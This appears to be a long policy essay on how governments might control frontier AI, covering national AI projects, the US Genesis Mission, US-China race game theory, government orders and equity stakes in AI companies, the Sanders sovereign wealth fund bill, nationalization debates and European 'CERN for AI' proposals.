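Gladstone AI, a company run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had already written a report on AI risk for the State Department. Its *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines what a national project would need to survive espionage and sabotage. It presumes that China and other powers have probably already penetrated the leading labs. It singles out China because China has the engineers, the electricity and, for now, the chips to compete.

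Much of the danger would come from the hardware. Many data center parts come from China, and Taiwan makes and packages most advanced AI chips. A project that used today's supply chain might install Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its data centers, and moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. One method of physical attack, which the published version redacts, would cost about $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months or more.

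This is a problem for the argument that a national project would be both faster and safer. A government would give up part of its lead if it waited for clean components, but if it built at once it would remain vulnerable and might not be able to retrofit the buildings later.

The same measures could also weaken oversight. Vetting, sealed sites and tight control of information keep out journalists, outside engineers and most members of Congress as well as spies. If inspectors need the project's clearance to enter, its managers can revoke the clearance of an inspector who displeases them. A design that addressed both security and oversight would give some outsiders, such as an inspector general or a congressional staff with its own engineers, clearances that the project could not revoke.

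### How large a national training run could be

A government that pooled the country's chips could train a much larger model than any one company can. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a unified national project could allow the United States to carry out a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. Epoch's earlier work had examined whether the compute in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold every year, which would bring them to that size by the end of the decade.

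That is 3,000 times the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order made developers report to the government. It would also be two or three years ahead of the trend. At fourfold growth a year, that would make it 16 to 64 times the size it would otherwise be.

The estimate mainly assumes that the government would spend heavily and that one organization would get the chips that many now share. Epoch puts the yearly cost below NASA's share of the economy during the Apollo program, which peaked at roughly 0.7 percent, or more than $200 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion. Epoch thinks consolidating the chips would bring progress forward by about a year even if the government gave no other substantial help. The project would also need electricity for all those chips, which is much easier to secure for a government that can order utilities and equipment makers to give the project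 priority.

No such project had begun by December 2026, so the 2027 date is now mostly an estimate of what an earlier start might have achieved. The estimated one-year gain from consolidation holds up better, because it depends only on the chips being spread among several owners. But that gain is modest, since a government would get it once, by merging the labs, and growth would then return to its earlier rate with a single team. A year's worth of compute also may not produce a year's worth of improvement in ability, now that developers get so much of their improvement from refinements after the main training run.

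### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the federal program that borrows most openly from the Manhattan Project, is meant to apply AI to science rather than to build frontier AI. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories into one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for science and to build AI agents that propose hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

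The order does not set AGI as a goal. Companies take part as suppliers and research partners, and 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed agreements with the department by the end of that year. The companies still train their own frontier models and choose whom to sell them to. The order could not appropriate money, and the department's first large funding announcement for the mission totaled a little over $320 million, a tiny fraction of the annual cost of Epoch's scenario.

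| | USCC proposal (2024) | Aschenbrenner's Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI | Superintelligence before China | Faster scientific research |
| Role of the AI companies | Contractors | Merged into one effort | Suppliers and partners |
| Money | Multiyear contracts, no sum given | Trillions from Congress | Energy Department budgets |
| Could others train frontier models? | Yes, if they could get the chips | In practice, hardly | Yes |
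| Checks named | None | Chain of command, Congress, courts | Yearly report to the president |

The mission could still matter to a later project because it gives the Energy Department, which also maintains the nuclear arsenal, some practice in running AI on secure computers and working with all the leading labs. An administration that wanted to centralize frontier AI would already have some of the contracts and clearances it needed.

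### The argument for a national race

Aschenbrenner's essay, Gladstone's report and the commission's proposal share an argument, although none of them sets it out quite like this:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that might soon follow it, would give the country that had it first a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. China is close enough to get there first.
3. Private companies can neither protect the technology from theft nor pay for it.
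4. A government project could do both, and would be at least as fast.

The claim about decisive advantage depends on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to follow AGI and compress decades of military progress into a few years. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps two or three decades destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so a decisive advantage over China would have to include a way to disable its nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could provide one, for example by locating submarines. But someone would still have to build the sensors and interceptors, which takes longer than developing software.

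*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, rejects his picture of AGI as one all-powerful oracle and army. It argues that if AGI is more like "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools, governments can protect the military applications without controlling everything else. Aschenbrenner could answer that AGI, unlike electricity, could design weapons on request. Whether governments can protect only the military applications depends largely on whether the dangerous abilities come from the general model itself or from specialized work on top of it. In software security, at least, they already come largely from the general model.

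The evidence that China is racing to AGI is weaker than the commission's language implied. The recommendation cites none, and critics immediately complained that the case for a militarized race was weak. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful tool. According to Luong, open models need less compute to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers could use them throughout their factories and collect industrial data that nobody else has. American controls on training compute might not prevent that advantage, and a national AGI project would not address it.

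Policy goals can change quickly, and companies can pursue AGI without their government's approval. Aschenbrenner warns that China is not "out of the game" and could catch up by stealing American algorithms and weights. The House Homeland Security Committee gave this worry some support when it found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This is usually done by asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another on the answers. A project that sold no access to its models would prevent this, which makes the finding a better argument for a closed project than anything in the 2024 recommendation. However, a closed project would also deny the best models to all legitimate customers.

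The claim that companies cannot manage alone has held up only in part. Aschenbrenner thought that a startup's poor security would hand superintelligence to the Chinese government, and Gladstone's presumption that spies are already inside the labs supports that concern. But events have not supported the advocates' argument about funding. Dubach found that the infrastructure boom was largely on Aschenbrenner's schedule without trillions of dollars from Congress, so private investors have paid for what he thought might need a government.

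The original Manhattan Project is poor evidence that a state project would keep secrets better than companies do. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. More recently, hackers whom American officials linked to China stole the background-check files of millions of federal employees from the government's personnel office. A state project could impose rules on staff that companies cannot, but it would also gather the country's best algorithms in one place, where one spy could reach all of them.

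The Manhattan Project may also be the wrong model even for people who want the government to lead. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) regard American leadership in AGI as vital but call the narrow wartime model a strategic mistake. They prefer the Apollo program, which drew on the whole of society. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Apollo's funding and purpose were public. A similarly open AI program would be easier for Congress and the press to follow, but it would lose much of the secrecy that Aschenbrenner and Gladstone want from a project.

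### What rivals would do

If the advocates are right that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, China's leaders have every reason to believe it too. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race, that the advantage would be decisive and that governments understand this, also make the race extremely dangerous for the United States. A rival facing permanent defeat might go to war to prevent it. A government rushing to win might lose control of the system it was building. And a project that won might concentrate so much power that it undermined democracy at home.

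They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back, and races only out of fear that the other will. Some invented numbers, representing how good each outcome is for the United States, illustrate the difference.

| | China holds back | China races |
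|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If the value of winning alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every probability, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

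Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on winning alone being worse than mutual restraint, which they believe because of the three dangers. Someone who trusts the American government with superintelligence, and expects its engineers to keep control of it, will value winning more and will want to race. Even someone who accepts their ranking of outcomes should race if China seems likely to cheat. With these numbers, a fifty-fifty chance of Chinese restraint is too low to justify holding back. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable, but it depends heavily on inspections that could reveal a secret training run, and neither government has let the other carry any out.

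*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts instead that rivals would sabotage the project. A state that saw another making a bid for superintelligence would start with spying, go on to cyberattacks that quietly spoiled training runs, and if necessary attack power plants or data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It objects to a Manhattan Project for AI because the plan presumes that rivals would accept a lasting defeat rather than act to prevent it. The project would also be harder to hide than the 1940s one in the desert, because satellites can see a data center that uses as much power as a city.

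Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to compete in AI. They want it to make more of its own chips, adopt AI in its armed forces and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. But they oppose a declared attempt to win the competition outright.

Advocates of a project have several answers to the threat of sabotage. Rivals may not know when to act, because a better algorithm doesn't show up on a satellite photograph. Spoiling one training run would delay a project without ending it. Bombing data centers on American soil would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so the threat may not be credible until China is desperate. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States keep a comfortable lead, so that it has time to slow down for safety, and then offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for giving up the race. This would require China to be patient while it fell behind.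 The Soviet Union refused a somewhat similar offer in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb.

Private companies could face sabotage too. An American company on the verge of superintelligence would alarm Beijing almost as much as a government project, and its data centers would probably be easier to attack. But Chinese officials can treat a company's large training run as work on a commercial product, which most such runs have been. If the United States announced a national project to build superintelligence first, they could not treat it that way, and advisers in Beijing who wanted a Chinese equivalent would have their best argument.

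## Nationalizing or part-owning the existing companies

A government that wants control of frontier AI can give orders to the leading companies, buy part of them or take them over, rather than build its own project. In 2026 the US government gave several such orders, President Trump talked about buying shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of every AI company above a fairly low size threshold.

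### From contracts to a takeover

Contracts give a government the least control. An agency can set conditions when it buys AI services, but a company that dislikes them can turn the business down. Licenses and binding orders apply even to companies that sell nothing to the government. A government can also become a shareholder. A small stake gives it part of the profit and a few votes, while half the shares and board seats let it block most decisions. In a full takeover, it owns the whole company and appoints the managers.

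| Form of control | What the government gains | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Conditions on the work it pays for | The Pentagon's purchases of AI services |
| Licenses and orders | A say over what companies sell, and when | The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic |
| Minority shares | Part of the profit, a few votes | 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel |
| Half the shares, with board seats | Power to block decisions, and often to make them | Sanders's bill, not enacted |
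| Full takeover | Choice of managers and goals | None in AI |

Control does not always increase with ownership. An official who can block a product's sale has more power over it than a shareholder with a tenth of the votes, and even a single share can give its holder significant control if it carries special rights. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government demanded a "golden share" as a condition of its approval. The Congressional Research Service explains in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that such a share can give its holder a veto over major decisions. According to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the administration has used its share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

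Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke named the gradual kind of control in *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 report for the think tank Convergence Analysis. They thought a single government-run project was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, since the industry already had huge private investment and reached into much of the economy. They expected officials to add controls one after another as worries about national security grew, making regulation harder to distinguish from nationalization. The government would take full ownership only as a last resort. Thierer uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, so people may agree on a policy but not on whether the term applies to it.

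Cheng and Katzke's forecast has held up better than Aschenbrenner's. The labs have not merged, but officials have pulled several of the levers.

### Orders without ownership

In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let the armed forces use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. The company refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, or to label it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it like a supplier that a foreign enemy could exploit. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures.

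The technology newsletter Platformer doubted the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic's limits had nothing to do with the dispute. It argued that the law constrains AI so little that, if Anthropic gave in, nothing would stop the Pentagon from building the systems the company feared. It also cited a lawsuit in which three large unions accused the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security of using AI for mass surveillance based on people's opinions.

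In this case a private company was a check on the state. Anthropic knew what the Pentagon wanted, could refuse it, could back the refusal by withholding its service, and did not answer to Hegseth. But it had no duty to refuse, and the Pentagon could turn to other companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order. The check also depended on Anthropic being private. If the government had held half its shares and half its board seats, Hegseth's colleagues would have been on both sides of the negotiation.

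The Commerce Department went further in June than the Pentagon had. On June 12 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. An executive order issued the same month asked developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

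An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, described the result as a licensing system in practice. What happened to Anthropic in June gives other companies a good reason to volunteer. Under the 2026 system, officials can see a model before release and block it, but outsiders can see little of what the officials do. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

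Courts offer limited help against this kind of order. Congress rewrote the export control law in 2018 and exempted decisions under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but it cannot easily argue that the order was arbitrary.

The administration's Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, has no statutory authority, so it can only make requests of companies or rely on an agency such as the Commerce Department to compel them.

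### Small stakes

Trump's administration was already buying stakes in companies before he turned to AI. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which it acquired stakes in little more than a year, in industries from critical minerals to nuclear energy. The first was Intel, in August 2025. The government became Intel's largest shareholder by acquiring 433 million shares for $8.9 billion, much of which it had already promised the company as grants under the CHIPS Act, a law to subsidize chip factories.

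The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. An essay from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars who study how law shapes the economy, calls this "capital without control, ownership without governance". The essay criticizes the arrangement for letting the state invest heavily while avoiding the public duties that ownership might bring.

On June 5, 2026, Trump suggested doing something similar with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to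 give the US government...*). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake in itself. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

In an interview with TIME published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs. Asked why the government had not taken shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also claimed that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. On December 1 the news site Semafor reported that he had raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Trump raised idea of US government taking equity stake in Nvidia* (2026). Nobody had announced a deal with the labs or Nvidia by early December.

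Stakes of this size would share some wealth but very little formal control, because the other shareholders can outvote a 5 percent holder on anything they care about. Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that people like Altman and Trump might be trying to "buy off the public". His complaint is fair as far as votes go, but the U.S. Steel share shows that a government can get control without a large stake if it negotiates for a veto. Trump has not described what rights he would want.

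### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on June 18, 2026. In a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that developers trained their models on the books, journalism, computer code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He concludes that the public has a claim on the proceeds, as Alaskans have on their state's oil. Alaska's fund, set up fifty years ago from oil revenue, pays every resident a yearly dividend.

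The tax would fall on any company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level in Biden's 2023 order. That threshold is low enough to include a mid-sized maker of network switches that sells to data centers, as well as Nvidia and the frontier labs, although the official summary describes the taxed companies as the largest AI companies. Business customers that spent above a set amount on AI products would have to report the purchases to the tax authorities, which would help the Treasury find the sellers.

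Companies would pay the tax in newly issued stock, enough for the Treasury to hold 50 percent of the shares afterward. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. Whenever the company later issued stock, including stock for employees, it would have to issue the same amount to the fund. The company could not use its charter or a shareholder vote to refuse. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, singles out this provision for criticism.

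The fund would receive stock in the same proportions as the existing classes of shares. Some technology founders keep control through special shares with extra votes. Under this rule, a founder with 60 percent of the votes would end up with 30 percent, and the fund would hold half of the votes as well as half of the value.

**Separation.** Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell many things besides AI. The Senate bill would give them 90 days to split off their AI businesses, so that the public would get half of the AI business and none of the rest. AT&T, by comparison, had about two years to carry out its breakup after its 1982 settlement with the government. The separated company could not belong to an entity in any other line of business, share a director with one or enter a joint venture with one. Read literally, this rule would also force Amazon and Google to give up their large investments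 in Anthropic, and it would cut Google's AI laboratory off from the advertising profits that fund it.

A new seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The commission would have a chair, a vice-chair, and one member each for labor, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving.

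**Votes and board seats.** The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but the fund's directors could pursue these goals at the company's expense without fear of a lawsuit. The commission would have to publish its votes every three months.

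The fund would often have more than the equal representation on each board that Sanders describes, because many small shareholders never vote. If the owners of four-fifths of the private shares voted, they would cast 40 votes for every 50 from the fund, giving the fund about 56 percent of the total. Under the usual rules for electing directors, whoever has a majority of the votes cast can fill every seat.

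**Dividends.** Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which would allow $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the country. If the fund held only Altman's 5 percent of the same companies, each person would get about $100.

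Congress would have to approve the payments and could spend the money on health care, schools or housing instead. It is also unclear where the cash would come from, because under the bill no payment would require selling the fund's shares, and fast-growing technology companies usually pay out little of their profit. The fund could not bail out a failing AI company. A crash would shrink the dividend, though Sanders argues that the public could not lose money because it would have paid nothing for the shares.

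The bill has not become law. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a president who opposed a new version could veto it.

### Could a president dominate the commission?

To protect the commissioners, the bill would let a president remove one only on the grounds that the 1946 Act set for atomic energy commissioners, such as neglect of duty. The same wording protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices competition. On June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that this protection violated the Constitution. The majority reasoned that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The ruling overturned the 1935 precedent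 that had allowed such protections.

The ruling might not cover a commission that only voted shares. The Court listed issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing on behalf of the United States as executive powers, and the AI commission would do none of these. But the Court also held that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" Congress's mandate against private parties, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Pushing private companies toward five goals that Congress had chosen looks very much like executing such a mandate. On the same day, the Court upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new commission would lack. A president who fired an AI commissioner would therefore probably win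 in court.

The lists of names would then be the main defense. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the House speaker would write those for the other three. The minority party would write no lists, although its senior committee members would be consulted on five of the seats. If one party held the White House and both chambers, the president's allies would write every list. They would have to leave three seats for people outside their party, but they could list friendly independents.

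The 1946 Act staggered its commissioners' terms so that no president could replace them all at once. Sanders's bill gives all seven commissioners five-year terms and does not stagger them, so they would all leave at about the same time. It also sets no quorum. A president could dismiss several commissioners, and if the congressional leaders were slow to send new lists, those who remained would go on voting half the shares in every large AI company.

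Congress could fix much of this even after Slaughter. The Congressional Research Service suggests supermajority votes and quorum rules, which stop an agency from acting with too few members. With at most four commissioners from one party, requiring five votes would force the majority to persuade at least one commissioner from outside the party. Letting the minority leaders write three of the lists would make that commissioner harder to handpick. These rules could block bad decisions, but they would not stop a president from firing every commissioner and leaving nobody to vote the public's shares.

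Judged by the four questions about checks, the commission would check the companies fairly well and the president poorly. Its directors would see what each company's board saw, and its votes could block a board's plans. But whoever controlled the commission would have people inside every frontier developer in the country, and the firms that now compete to expose each other's failings would have the same largest owner.

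As a safeguard against that, the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. This would also get in the way of safety. Sanders's office presents the bill as a way for the public to slow AI down. If the commission decided that a new kind of model was too dangerous to release, it would want to delay the release at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, since a company that waited alone would lose customers to the others. The clause appears to prohibit the commission from using its votes to do this.

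### What a president could do without Congress

Trump has said that he would not nationalize the labs, but a later president might want to, and might not wait for a law.

The Defense Production Act would not be enough to nationalize or part-own an AI company, because it covers orders and materials and does not let the government take a company's shares or replace its managers. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The act's regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the act against Anthropic, a court might have had to decide whether Claude without its restrictions was a product Anthropic already sold or a new one.

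In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the country's steel mills because a strike was about to close them. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman this power. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

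Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has been silent. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest group because Congress had considered giving presidents a power of seizure in 1947 and had chosen other remedies. Congress has never voted on whether a president may seize an AI company, so an order to do so might fall in the zone of twilight. The Korean War did not persuade five of the justices who ruled against Truman, which suggests that a race with China would not be enough by itself to justify a seizure. But Youngstown protects Congress's authority more than it protects companies, so it would not block a seizure that Congress had authorized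 by law.

Whoever did the seizing, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, which usually means the market price. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion when Sanders introduced his bill, and the company was worth far more when it went public in November. Buying Anthropic alone at its November price would cost more than the Pentagon spends in a year.

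Sanders's bill calls the transfer a tax to avoid compensating the owners, since courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. They might make an exception here because the government would be demanding a specific asset, half of a company, instead of money. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed payment to raisin growers whom the Department of Agriculture had ordered to hand over part of their crop to support prices, 47 percent of it in one year. The government could reply that it would not take anyone's existing shares, since the companies would issue new ones. Opponents could also argue that the levy is a tax on property. The Constitution requires such "direct" taxes to be divided among the states in proportion to their populations, and this one would not be. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill.

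These limits constrain the government much less when a company agrees to a deal than when it is forced into one. Intel accepted the government as a shareholder, and Nvidia and its rival AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue from some chip sales in return for permission to export. The LPE Project essay quotes the lawyer Peter Harrell, who finds that the government has "colorable legal authority" to take stakes far more often and on a much larger scale than it used to. An AI company that needs export permission, federal contracts and a quick review of its next model has many reasons to agree to a stake, and a company that agrees has little to sue over. A president who wanted partial control could therefore get it most easily by negotiating privately with each company, with little control by Congress or the courts.

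### The dispute over public ownership

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further than Sanders in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Zeteo, 2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that threatens people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives, and concludes that no oligarch should own it. Anthropic thinks regulators should block the release of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which Ackerman treats as permission to hurt up to 50 at a time. That reading is uncharitable, since a threshold for blocking a release does not excuse smaller harms, which other laws still cover. But it is reasonable to object to a company helping to set the threshold.

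Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, so a few days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted to expropriate the companies, and suggested giving their owners $20 and bus fare. The Takings Clause rules out that payment unless the shares are worthless. He also worries that the AI industry is embedding itself in what he calls the Security State. Nationalization would give the technology to the same government, so his plan needs a way to keep the security agencies out of it. The Pentagon's behavior toward Anthropic shows how hard they might push.

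In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should take them over and align their models with democratic values instead of profit. People who distrusted corporate AI started both companies, they write, but market incentives then co-opted both. Their proposal answers the legal problem better than Ackerman does, because compensation for a failing company would be small. But the public would get the companies only after investors had decided they were not worth keeping. Investors have not decided that, and Anthropic's stock market debut in November was the largest on record.

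Thierer opposes every version, including the small stakes. He argues that if officials own part of the industry, they have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies compete for political favor instead of customers. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares. President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of it, and Kahn found that it had become so protective of the existing airlines that he worked to abolish it. Thierer also thinks that the United States would lose its lead over China under public ownership, and that officials with a stake in a chatbot would try to influence what it tells people. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

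The airline example concerns regulation rather than ownership, so it counts against licensing as much as against Sanders's fund. Thierer's worry about speech has more direct support, because an official used the special right attached to the U.S. Steel share to overrule a business decision for political reasons. The same official could object to an AI model's answer about an election. Thierer's position is weaker on the companies' own power. He treats competition as the main protection against abuse, but only a few companies lead frontier AI, and their executives are also unelected.

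Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a narrower objection. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports his argument that a government cannot regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it, because it also buys from the company, taxes it and may have to prosecute it. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would have to take the shares from their current owners. Sanders would reply that the public's writing was also a resource, and that the companies had already taken it.

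DeHaven's point about neutrality is harder to answer. Alaska paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and under Sanders's bill every American's payment would similarly vary with the price of AI shares. The Nation (2026) argues that money is a fairly small part of the reason for taking stakes. That may be true for the people who design the fund, but voters would see the check every year. If a commission delayed a profitable model because it was dangerous, it would reduce that payment, and voters would complain to Congress.

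## A CERN for AI

Most governments, including Canada's and Poland's, have no frontier AI company to nationalize. If they want some control over the technology, they can regulate foreign companies, buy from them on whatever terms they offer, or join other countries in building an alternative. Advocates often call this alternative a "CERN for AI", but they use the phrase for at least three different institutions, all of which would leave others free to train frontier models.

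### Three institutions with one name

The oldest meaning of "a CERN for AI" is a shared research facility. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, proposed one in the New York Times in 2017. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems in AI and that companies cared too much about their own products, so governments should fund an international effort whose results would belong to everyone. Hoos and Irgens, who are both on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, write in *The European Commission is playing with words* that European scientists have wanted something similar for nearly ten years. Such a center would give researchers computers and colleagues that no university can offer, but it would not exist to compete with OpenAI.

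Others use the phrase to mean a laboratory for AI safety research. Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the world might eventually need a neutral, international body like CERN, focused on AI safety. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian something similar that October. Such a laboratory would train models mainly to study how they go wrong.

The third meaning is a frontier developer for countries that do not have one. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, took up this version in 2024. Its *CERN for AI* envisages enough computing infrastructure for Europe to build its own frontier models. By February 2025 Hassabis was also proposing a joint developer, a "CERN for AGI" in which countries would work together on the most advanced systems while a separate agency, like the one that inspects nuclear plants, watched for unsafe projects elsewhere.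 His version comes closest to a monopoly, because the agency would have to act on any unsafe projects it found. But he did not call for a ban on other developers, unlike the supporters of MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium with the sole right to build the most advanced AI.

The European Commission has applied the phrase "CERN for AI" to several projects. In July 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed pooling Europe's AI research on CERN's model, and in February 2025 she told a Paris summit that she had launched the idea. The Commission then described two programs as akin to a CERN for AI. One is a set of "gigafactories", very large data centers for training AI. The other supports the use of AI in science. ITPro's *Will the future of AI be made in Europe?* describes a virtual institute at the core of this second program. Hoos and Irgens complain that neither program resembles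 CERN, a single laboratory under a binding treaty, with funding that can outlast the governments that signed it. Data centers and research grants are useful, but the people who run them don't have to decide what a frontier model should be allowed to do.

On December 2, 2026, the Commission and seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) came closer to the third meaning by launching the European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI, a non-profit laboratory that promises to practice open science. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, it will take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. The release describes this research as going beyond large language models, so EFAI may not try to match the products American companies sell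 today. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

### The Blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument for a frontier developer of this kind. Its 29 authors include Hoos and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. They want the developer's members to be "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and data centers but could not sustain frontier development alone. The paper does not list any, but elsewhere CFG names Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India as bridge powers that the EU should work with.

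These countries now face a choice between what the Blueprint calls dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can read their data, raise the price or cut them off. If they avoid those models, their companies and armed forces fall behind. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw its two best models was an example of the danger of dependency. Four days later, Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, asked the Dutch government to take the lead, with European partners, in creating the conditions for frontier development. They argued that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions.

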